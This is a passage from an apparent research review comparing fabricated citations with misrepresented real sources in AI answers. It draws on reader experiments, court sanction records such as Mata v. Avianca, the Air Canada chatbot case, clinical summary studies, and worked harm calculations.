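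The annotators' usefulness ratings did not reflect how well the sources supported the answers. Annotators rated Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones, but citations fully supported only 15% of Gemini's sentences. Readers who judge an answer by how helpful it seems may favour a system that misreports its sources over one that copies them clumsily. The 15% figure comes from Gemini's "double-check" feature in August and September 2024, so it doesn't show how current versions perform.

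The timings probably understate the work for ordinary readers. In the purpose-built systems, annotators compared each sentence with passages of about 1,000 characters, while many AI search tools link to a whole page. The experiment also timed people who were paid to check, and didn't test whether quicker checking would lead more people to do it.

Quotations would help only with some kinds of misrepresentation. In the *Second Life* case, for example, a reader would have needed the sentences around the quoted words to see who was speaking.

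None of these timings covers invented sources. Readers can often discover that a web page is invented by clicking the link, but they may need longer to confirm that a book or court case does not exist, because a failed search can also mean that they looked in the wrong place.

### Passing an answer on or acting on it

The experiments provide more evidence about belief than about action. Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. An accurate summary can also change someone's mind, so the shift does not by itself measure the effect of an error.

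Doubting an answer seems to make people only slightly less likely to share it. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated major hallucinations as much less accurate than minor ones, but they shared 11.4% of the major ones and 12.3% of the minor ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The warning made people doubt false answers and dislike them more often, but it had no significant effect on how often they shared them. Participants were clicking buttons in a survey, so real sharing could differ.

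In Li and Aral's experiment, links made people more willing to share, and a bad link did not noticeably reduce the effect. A friend who receives a copied answer may not receive its links. The friend then can't check them, so it no longer matters whether a link was dead or led to a page that contradicted the answer.

Readers' reactions can also affect the reliability of future systems, because chatbot companies use feedback to improve their models. Nahar and colleagues therefore included "like" and "dislike" buttons. Participants liked 52% of the minor hallucinations and disliked 28%. A company that relied on this feedback alone would often reward answers with small falsehoods, although a model trained on comparisons of both versions would still learn to prefer normal answers. If readers rarely notice misreported sources, their feedback will do little to correct these errors.

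None of these experiments tracked whether a false answer affected someone's financial, legal or medical decisions. An answer about the colour of an object in space gives people little to act on, and Li and Aral asked people what they thought of an answer, not what they would do with it. People might check an answer more carefully before taking a drug than before rating it in a survey. In Worledge and colleagues' survey of 200 people, users preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions, partly because they wanted to know where the information came from.

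### Comparing fabrication with misrepresentation

To compare the two errors fairly, an experiment would have to give people the same false statement with the same consequences, and change only the source. The Norby example could supply three versions:

| Version | Statement | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Lending rose in 2023 | The real newspaper article |
| Misrepresentation | Lending fell in 2023 | The same article, which reports a rise |
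| Fabrication | Lending fell in 2023 | The "2024 Norby Reading Survey", which does not exist |

The researchers would assign people to the versions at random, let them open the links, and then ask them to make a decision that depended on the answer, such as whether to cut the library's budget. The invented survey would have to sound as trustworthy as the newspaper, or the experiment would partly measure the effect of the source's reputation. The researchers could record who noticed the error, who clicked, and who made a worse decision than people with the accurate version.

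None of the experiments described here does this. Li and Aral came nearest, because some of their bad links were broken and others led to irrelevant pages. A broken link resembles an invented source, and an irrelevant page resembles a real source that does not support the claim. Neither had a detectable effect on trust:

| Type of bad link | Change in trust, on a seven-point scale | Approximate 95% range |
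|---|---|---|
| Broken | −0.02 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| Irrelevant | −0.01 | −0.14 to +0.12 |

The ranges, calculated from the standard errors in the paper, show that the experiment reveals little about irrelevant links. Adding links to an answer raised trust by only 0.09 points, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole gain without the experiment detecting it. The estimate is imprecise partly because only two questions had an irrelevant link, while five had a broken one.

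Those questions were also about different subjects, and the researchers did not randomly assign each question to a broken or an irrelevant link, so any difference between the two kinds of link could have come from the subject. Most importantly, the text of the answers stayed the same. The experiment tested whether people notice a bad link. To compare harm, it would have needed to test whether they believe a false statement because of the source beside it.

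The figures on checking do allow a rough calculation of how much the type of error could matter. Suppose that two false answers are equally believable, one with an invented source and one with a misreported source. For each:

> readers misled = readers who believe it at first × (1 − share who check × share of those who find the error)

Suppose also that everyone who checks discovers the invented source and nobody who checks discovers the misreported one. This is the largest possible difference in favour of fabrication being easier to catch. Of 100 people who believe each answer at first, the numbers still misled afterwards would be:

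| Share who check | Invented source | Misreported source |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 100 |
| 80% | 20 | 100 |

The 1% is close to how often people clicked on sources in AI Overviews, and the 10% is close to how often participants hovered over citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. At either rate, one misreported source would mislead almost the same number of people as one invented source. The 80% is a made-up figure for a workplace where checking is routine, such as a careful law firm. There, a misreported source could mislead five times as many people as an invented one.

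The calculation leaves out how often each error occurs and how much harm it does. It also assumes that people find the two answers equally believable before they check, and a direct experiment would need to test that assumption. A misreported claim credited to a familiar newspaper might be more persuasive than a claim credited to an unknown survey, but a model can also invent an article and credit it to the same newspaper.

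A direct experiment could also measure harm to the publisher. The studies of links measured trust in the answer, but not in the publisher it cited. A reader who finds that an article contradicts the answer can see that the publisher got it right, but someone who never opens the article may later learn that the claim was false and blame the publisher.

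## Records of harm in courts, customer service and health

Court and tribunal decisions often describe what an AI system wrote, who relied on it and what happened as a result, details that the experiments on readers left out. But a decision exists only if someone noticed the error and it came before a judge, so these records are better evidence of how errors cause harm than of how often they occur.

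### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting decisions about AI errors in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which the alleged use of AI remained unconfirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation.

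Many entries record a warning rather than a penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and 158 listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

Charlotin labels errors as "fabricated", "false quotes" or "misrepresented", and a decision can have several labels. The introduction to the database defines a case but not these labels. A count of 50 consecutive entries, dated 19 to 29 May 2026, gives some idea of the mix. Two had no label, and the other 48 break down as follows:

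| Label | Decisions with this label | Of those, decisions with nothing fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 42 | – |
| Misrepresented | 28 | 2 |
| False quotes | 14 | 5 |

These decisions cover less than two weeks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole database. Social Science Space also reported that fabricated citations were the most common type of error in court incidents up to December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were frequent too.

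Misrepresentation rarely appeared without fabrication. Only one of the 48 decisions, *Butler v. Fidelity*, was labeled "misrepresented" alone, and it ended in a warning. The two errors may appear together because careless use of a chatbot produces both, or because a court that finds an invented case then reads the rest of the filing more closely.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise, though. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries came from earlier quarters.

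Results from an experiment with older models were less encouraging. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They counted citations that led to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

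Neither trend provides much evidence about misrepresentation, because invented cases are the most common error in the database and the experiment did not count misdescribed cases.

### Invented rulings and misrepresented ones

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline, and their filing cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers pointed this out, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by the rulings and submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented ruling.

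Castel attached one of the fake rulings to his decision as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis then imported the fake ruling's text, with links to other fake cases. The databases removed it within days. By June 2026, only one other court had cited the fake ruling, in a decision about the danger of hallucinated cases.

Other filings misdescribe real rulings. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, a man without a lawyer wanted the court to make his opponents disclose evidence. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that one case he cited in support did not involve the disclosure of evidence. He also quoted a sentence as coming from *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*, but that case is real, concerns a request for an arrest warrant, and does not contain the sentence.

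His opponents had complained about fabricated authority, but the court still had to do its own research. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) reports that the court confirmed the quotations did not appear in any case on Westlaw. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, warned him and required a certification about AI with any future filing, but imposed no penalty.

Will's 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a year later, describes a brief that a law firm filed for the plaintiffs on 22 January. Five days later the defendants reported that it contained fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a general principle about the financial interests of company managers. The *Perconti* ruling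 is about the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle.

The order also refers to "fictitious citations", but the lawyer insisted that the authorities were real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, also describes the cases as real. At least the *Perconti* error was a misrepresentation, but the order doesn't list every error in the brief.

Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 himself, but spared the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

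The correction in *Leiske* removed only the part of the error that could be found by a text search rather than by reading. An Oregon court objected to a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Vaquill reports that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. Payments in that case totaled $110,204, the largest sum for any US entry involving a lawyer, though such totals can include the other side's legal fees.

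### What the penalties reveal about seriousness

The penalties do not follow the type of error in any obvious way:

| Decision | Error | Who noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | At least six invented rulings, among other errors | Opposing lawyers | $5,000 fine |
| *Davis v. Marion County* (2026) | Two invented cases | Not given in the database | $2,000 fine |
| *An v. Archblock* (2025) | Real cases cited for the wrong points, with false quotations | Opposing side and judge | Warning |
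| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | False quotations and misrepresented rulings | Opposing lawyers | $2,500 fine |
| *Matter of Matos* (2025) | Three misrepresentations of case law | Not given in the database | Public censure |
| *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026) | Four false quotations | Not given in the database | Six-month disqualification and referral to the bar |

The details of *Davis*, *Miller* and *Matos* come from Charlotin's list. Other decisions involve more than one kind of error, so the penalty for each kind can't be determined. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, for example, Charlotin recorded four fabrications, two false quotations and five misrepresentations, with a single penalty of $6,000. Even the entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresentations as well as ten fabrications.

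The judges in *Mata* and *Leiske* treated inventing a case and misstating a real one as breaches of the same duty. Under the rule that applied in each case, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge Castel's comment in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Judge Will repeated it in *Leiske* and added that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer put false citations before a court. Neither judge suggested that a real case name made a false statement of law less serious.

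Judges seem to care more about how the lawyer responded once the errors were noticed. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who filed invented quotations and misstated rulings, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour and referred him for possible discipline.

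A fine is therefore a poor measure of the harm an error does, because it punishes carelessness and dishonesty as well. It also leaves out the time other people spend dealing with the error. In *Leiske*, the defendants' lawyers had to write another letter listing the errors that remained after the correction.

The errors often do not change the result of the case. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won the dispute despite their faulty brief. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another lawyer who asked Claude to correct invented quotations and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

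An error that reaches a judge's own decision could do more damage. Charlotin lists a judge as well as a lawyer under "party using AI" for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal decided in May 2026. The appeal court reversed the judgment. Charlotin records one fabricated case and one misrepresented legal rule, but does not explain what part either played in the reversal.

### Why the record misses misrepresented cases

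An error has to pass three tests before it enters Charlotin's database, and an invented case is more likely to pass each of them.

1. **Someone has to notice it.** Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation that offers a free tool for looking up citations. The tool shows whether a case exists, but not whether the case supports the argument. That takes a careful reading of the ruling, which an opponent with little time or money may skip.
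2. **The court has to connect it with AI.** A case that does not exist points strongly to a chatbot. A real case cited for the wrong point can look like ordinary bad lawyering, which existed long before LLMs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's checking system found several citation errors in briefs that predate these models. In 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the court only implied that someone had used AI.
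3. **The court has to write about it.** A judge may simply ignore a weak citation, or reject the argument without discussing where it came from.

The UNC Law Library says "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and then only if the court reported it. Even counts of reported decisions differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797.

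The 48 labelled decisions from May show how much this could matter. In 42 of them a party had fabricated something, while six contained only false quotations or misrepresentations. Suppose that a filing with something fabricated in it is *k* times as likely to end up in the database as one without. The actual ratio between the two kinds of filing is then:

> filings with only false quotations or misrepresentations ÷ filings with fabrications = (6 × *k*) / 42

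If *k* is 1, the filings with fabrications are seven times as common as the filings without them. If *k* is 7, the two kinds are equally common, and if *k* is 20, the filings without fabrications are nearly three times as common. Nobody has measured *k*, so the database cannot show which error lawyers and litigants file more often.

Automatic checking could eventually help fill the gap. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson took 1,000 excerpts from real court briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 LLM-written descriptions of rulings. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors overall and 83.2% of the misrepresentations. But its F1 score was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Someone would still have to read the rulings, some of which are available only in paid databases.

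### A refund that the airline's own page ruled out

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) is unusual because the tribunal could put a monetary value on the error. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, and the tribunal found in Moffatt's favour.

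The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after the journey. Moffatt bought two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

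Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not explained why customers should check one part of it against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

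The customer received an answer that contradicted the page it linked to. The cause of the error is unknown. *AI Gone Wild*, a commentary by the law firm Manatt, calls the refund policy "fabricated". The chatbot may have invented the policy, misread the policy page, or repeated an old rule that someone had written into the chatbot.

The decision does not provide enough information to settle this, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot. The decision does not show that the system used retrieval. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used an LLM. Rivers also had only a screenshot of part of a web page, and inferred that the link led to that page.

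None of this affected the award. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which covers any careless and misleading statement that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed as a result. An invented policy would have met that test as easily as a misread one. Willison (2026) quotes a similar argument about AI summaries, that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers and so should not escape liability by using AI.

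The link did not prevent the loss either. The decision does not mention whether Moffatt opened it, but studies of AI search find that few people open such links. Rivers considered it reasonable to rely on the answer without checking it against the rest of the site.

### Health and reputation

Harm to patients is much less well documented. The health audit of AI Overviews found claims that physicians had warned against, but it did not study patients. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites 2024 research in which Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, added invented content to transcripts of medical conversations. The invented words were unsupported additions to a real conversation, and a doctor who later relied on such a transcript might believe that the patient had said them.

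Auditors in Ontario found similar problems in AI note-taking tools intended for doctors. According to a CBC report from May 2026, reposted in home.social's *#aihallucinations* feed, the tools produced incorrect and incomplete information as well as hallucinations. The errors appeared while the province was choosing which systems to buy, so they are evidence of a risk to patients but not of an injury. The short report does not distinguish invented details from distorted ones.

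False quotations can damage a person's reputation even if they roughly match that person's opinions. Willison reproduces a correction in which The New York Times admitted that a remark it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, was an AI-generated summary of his views. Presenting the summary as his own words misrepresented him, and some of the content may also have been invented, since the correction does not make clear whether the AI system worked from a real speech or article.

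The defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had no part in that lawsuit, and the accusation was false. The journalist checked the answer, found the error and never published it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour. The answer misrepresented a real document, but ChatGPT had apparently been unable to open the link, in which case it made up the accusation without reading the complaint.

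Moffatt learned that the answer was wrong from a refused refund, and the journalist learned it by checking. A patient who follows bad advice may not find out. If the patient's condition worsens, the illness is an obvious explanation, and the patient and the doctor may not consider the AI answer as a cause.

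## Arguments over which error does more harm

No experiment has shown people the same false claim with an invented source and with a misreported one, so anyone who ranks the two errors has to rely on indirect evidence. Some researchers think misreporting is worse because readers are less likely to notice it. Others worry more about invented sources, because the claims attached to them may have no basis in fact. The type of error may also matter little compared with what the claim is about and what the reader does with it.

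### The argument that misrepresentation is worse

Magesh and colleagues treat a citation as a claim that the source supports the sentence. They therefore count a correct answer with an unsuitable citation as a hallucination, but a correct answer with no citation as only incomplete.

In their view, citing a real case for something it does not support is "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright". To find the error, a lawyer has to read and understand the case, judge its authority, and compare it with the claim. Looking up the name is often enough to find an invented case. Fan and colleagues make a similar point about research papers. A model may cite a suitable paper but make up details about it, and readers can easily miss the invented details unless they read the whole paper.

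In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 clinical notes that GPT-4 had written from 25 consultation transcripts. The doctors found 191 sentences that the transcripts did not support, including 82 fabrications and 56 "negations", which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues consider the negations the most concerning because people who read the note without the full consultation may not be able to tell what is true.

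The argument over which error does more harm depends on how readers check sources. A reader who never opens a source will miss both errors, and one who reads every source carefully should catch both. The difference is greatest for readers in between, such as a lawyer who confirms only that each case exists. That check exposes an invented case but makes a misreported one look verified.

The idea that a real citation earns more trust has less support. Links raised trust only slightly in Li and Aral's experiment, and an invented source can look as trustworthy as a real one until someone tries to open it. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that a citation is "easier to display than to verify".

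### The argument that fabrication is worse

When an AI system misreports a source, readers may be able to find the correct information by opening that source. Suppose a system writes that lending at Norby library fell in 2023 and links to a newspaper article. A reader who opens the article learns that lending rose. If the system had cited an invented survey instead, a reader who looked for it would learn only that it doesn't seem to exist, and still wouldn't know whether lending rose or fell.

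A real source may also limit how wrong an answer can be. Westlaw's answer about *Second Life* named the right case and used almost the right words, whereas an invented ruling can contain anything. But a small change can reverse the meaning, as when Westlaw reported the opposite of a court's decision.

Feldman and colleagues were also most concerned about fabrication, and called the ten made-up jobs in their CV experiment a "more credible" hallucination. But their example complicates the argument, because the real document made the fabrication more convincing.

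A study of hospital records offers some evidence on severity. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise 100 doctors' notes. Reviewers separated errors that contradicted the note from details that the note did not contain. An emergency physician then scored each error's potential for harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Multiplying the average score by the number of errors gives a rough total for each type:

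| Type of error | Number | Average potential harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Unsupported addition | 48 | 0.42 | 20 |

The most dangerous error was an addition. The summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. The physician scored this 6, for potential severe permanent harm. But GPT-4 made the error by filling a gap left when identifying details were removed from the hospital's records. At least 15 of the 48 additions came from such gaps, which doctors would not normally leave in their notes.

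Contradictions scored 0.28 higher on average (95% range about −0.6 to +1.1), but there were too few of them to establish a real difference. One physician did all the scoring, judging potential rather than actual effects on patients. Both types of error were misreports of a real note, so the study does not compare invented sources with real ones.

Readers can correct the error only if they open the source, and few do. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer that linked to the correct policy, but he still lost money. A real source is probably more useful to someone investigating the error later, such as an opposing lawyer.

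Fabrication may still do more damage to user experience, judged by what users notice and complain about. Müller and colleagues cite an analysis of app-store reviews in which people complained about made-up content, missing or invented sources, confident errors, and chatbots that failed to correct themselves when asked. Misreported sources are not on that list, possibly because users don't notice them or describe them as confident errors.

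### The argument that the distinction matters little

Müller and colleagues argue that the usual categories describe how a text relates to a source, but harm depends on how the text relates to its reader. One reader may notice a cautiously worded error and ignore it, while another acts on a confidently worded one. An annotator could give both errors the same label, although only the second reader is harmed.

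How much harm an error does also depends on what the claim is about. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions, sorts fabrications into three levels of severity. An invented medicine can directly harm a patient, an invented clinical value or laboratory test is misleading, and an invented administrative detail is "wrong, not dangerous". The benchmark counts each level separately because a single fabrication rate would hide these differences.

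The scores in the hospital study also varied more within each type of error than between the two types. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.25 for contradictions and 1.11 for additions, each roughly four times the gap between their averages. An error's type is therefore a poor predictor of how dangerous it is.

However, a true claim can also cause harm. Li and colleagues argue that people in law, medicine and research may need to know exactly what a document contains, including its mistakes. The summary that corrected the student's work on Confucius, for instance, is factually correct but misleads the teacher about what the student wrote. One reply is that harm depends on whether the answer is wrong about what the reader wanted to know. On this view, the summary was harmful because the teacher wanted to know about the student's work and the summary misreported it.

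A more serious objection is that the type of error affects whether anyone catches it. The type of error can therefore affect how many errors reach someone who acts on them, at least where people routinely look up sources, even if it has little effect on how severe each error is.

### Harm per error and total harm

For each type of error, these considerations fit into one formula:

> expected harm = frequency × chance of going unnoticed × reliance × severity

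Frequency is the number of such errors per 1,000 claims. The chance of going unnoticed is the share of errors that readers miss. Reliance is how much those readers act on the claim, and severity is the average harm when they do.

Multiplying the last three factors gives the harm per error, and multiplying that by frequency gives the total harm. Using averages assumes that the factors are independent, which may not be true. For example, people may check an answer about a drug dose more carefully than one about a film, so they could be most likely to notice the most severe errors.

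A type of error that does less harm each time may do more harm in total if it is more common. In the hospital study, the average contradiction was potentially more harmful than the average addition, but there were so many more additions that their combined harm score was almost three times that of the contradictions.

Asgari and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they compared hallucinations with omissions. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. About 44% of the hallucinated sentences were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were much more common overall, so there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A hospital deciding which problem to fix first therefore needs to know how often each type of error occurs as well as how serious it is.

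### A break-even calculation

HalluHard's results show how much frequency can matter. On its research questions, with web search, 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference and 46.2% cited a real work that did not fully support them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 7.0% and 22.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the ratio between the two errors:

> GPT-5.2: 46.2 / 6.4 ≈ 7.2
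>
> Claude Opus 4.5: 22.6 / 7.0 ≈ 3.2

If faulty references are counted as fabrications and unsupported claims as misrepresentations, GPT-5.2's misrepresentations do less total harm than its fabrications only if each one does less than about a seventh as much harm as a fabrication. For Opus 4.5, the threshold is about a third.

These thresholds apply to harm per error, which already includes the chance that a reader misses the error. Suppose 10% of readers check, and they find every faulty reference but no misreported sources. The ratio of undetected misreported sources to undetected faulty references then rises to about 8.0 for GPT-5.2 and 3.6 for Opus 4.5. If 80% of readers check, it rises to about 36 and 16. An undetected fabrication would then have to be that many times as harmful as an undetected misreport for the two kinds of error to do the same total harm.

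Differences in severity could still reverse the result, because HalluHard counts a claim as unsupported if even one detail goes beyond the source. Suppose that only one in ten of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims could seriously mislead someone, but that every faulty reference could. Out of 1,000 claims, about 46 misreported sources and 64 faulty references would then be harmful, making fabrication the more harmful error. This assumption favors that conclusion, since HalluHard also counts a wrong page number as a faulty reference.

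The calculation also depends on what counts as fabrication. Because the models could not open PDFs, they may have made up many of the details they credited to real papers. If about 43% of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims, or 35% of Opus 4.5's, were counted as fabrication instead, the two errors would be equally common. Fan and colleagues do not report how many claims were invented in this way.

Other tests produce different ratios. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) examined 300 references on neurological intensive care generated by GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. It found inaccuracies in 165 of them, and about half of those (85) matched no existing publication. These figures cover errors in the references themselves and exclude real papers cited for claims they don't support.

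In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues tested models on hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.62 inaccuracies and 0.24 fabrications per record, whereas fabrications were more common than inaccuracies in the emergency summaries. But the two studies define their categories differently, and Zhu and colleagues count some contradictions as fabrications.

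### Measurements and guesses

Researchers have measured parts of every factor in the formula, but rarely in a way that allows a comparison between the two errors:

| Factor | Measured | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Rates of both errors in particular tests | The ratio between them in everyday use |
| Chance of going unnoticed | How often people spot made-up statements, and how often they open links | How often people spot a misreported source compared with an invented one |
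| Reliance | Trust in answers and willingness to share them | How often people act on each type of error |
| Severity | Doctors' ratings of potential harm in clinical notes | The harm that actually follows, in medicine and elsewhere |

The gaps exist partly because most papers on hallucination report a single error rate, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) observes. Even researchers who record both the type and severity of errors do not always report how severe each type is. Zhu and colleagues counted inaccuracies, omissions and fabrications separately, but reported the harm per error only as an average across all types.

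Their study also compares the models with the hospital's own physicians. The average potential harm per error was 1.35 for GPT-5.1 and 1.32 for the physicians, on the same scale from 0 to 7. The physicians made fewer errors, 1.38 per record compared with 2.31, mainly because they left out less. They fabricated about as often as the models did, though perhaps for different reasons. One physician's record listed blood pressure drugs that the patient had not received.

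### Which error is a better sign of an unreliable system?

An error can be a useful warning even if it harms nobody. When a system invents a source, that casts doubt on its other citations. Court records seem to support this. Among the May 2026 decisions in Charlotin's database, 26 of the 42 filings with something fabricated also misrepresented a source. But this is weak evidence about the AI systems themselves, because closer reading by judges may explain some of the overlap and people often edit what a chatbot has written.

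A low rate of invented or missing sources is little assurance that a system reports its sources faithfully. With web search, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had almost the same rate of faulty references, but GPT-5.2 was about twice as likely to cite real works that did not support its claims. In the broadcasters' test, the four assistants misreported the broadcasters' content at similar rates, although Gemini had far more sourcing problems than the others.

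Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether sources supported Google's health overviews and whether the overviews were accurate, so misrepresentation does not reliably show whether an answer is wrong. It might be a better warning than fabrication that a system will make other errors, because a system that misreads one document may misread others. To find out which error better predicts failures on other tasks, researchers would need to count both errors on one set of tasks and then test the same systems on a different set.

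### Which error is easier to engineer away?

Invented sources are easier to fix than misreported ones, because a program can check that each source exists, or a developer can restrict the system to citing documents it has retrieved. In HalluHard, web search alone removed most of GPT-5.2's faulty references but barely changed the share of claims that misreported a real work.

Misrepresentation is harder to remove, but it can be reduced. Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text roughly halved the rate at which they silently corrected it. Fan and colleagues consider errors in detailed claims with citations "more tractable" than errors about obscure facts, because a system can spend more computing time finding and reading the source. Inventing an obscure fact may be the hardest error to prevent, since there may be no suitable document for the system to read.

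But instructions do not always work. Williams and colleagues told GPT-4 not to add anything to the doctors' notes, but 42% of its summaries still contained additions. Asgari and colleagues reduced major hallucinations in a set of 25 notes from four to one by changing the prompt. When they instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing, to organise the details more precisely, the number rose to 25.

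Fixing only the easier problem could also lead people to rely more on the answers that remain. Removing every claim with a faulty reference from GPT-5.2's answers would reduce the failures from 526 to 462 per 1,000 original claims. If both errors do equal harm, the benefit would disappear if readers became just 14% more likely to act on the remaining errors. For Opus 4.5, the figure is 31%. Greater trust would also help readers when the claims are correct, but nobody has measured whether removing invented sources increases reliance on the remaining answers.
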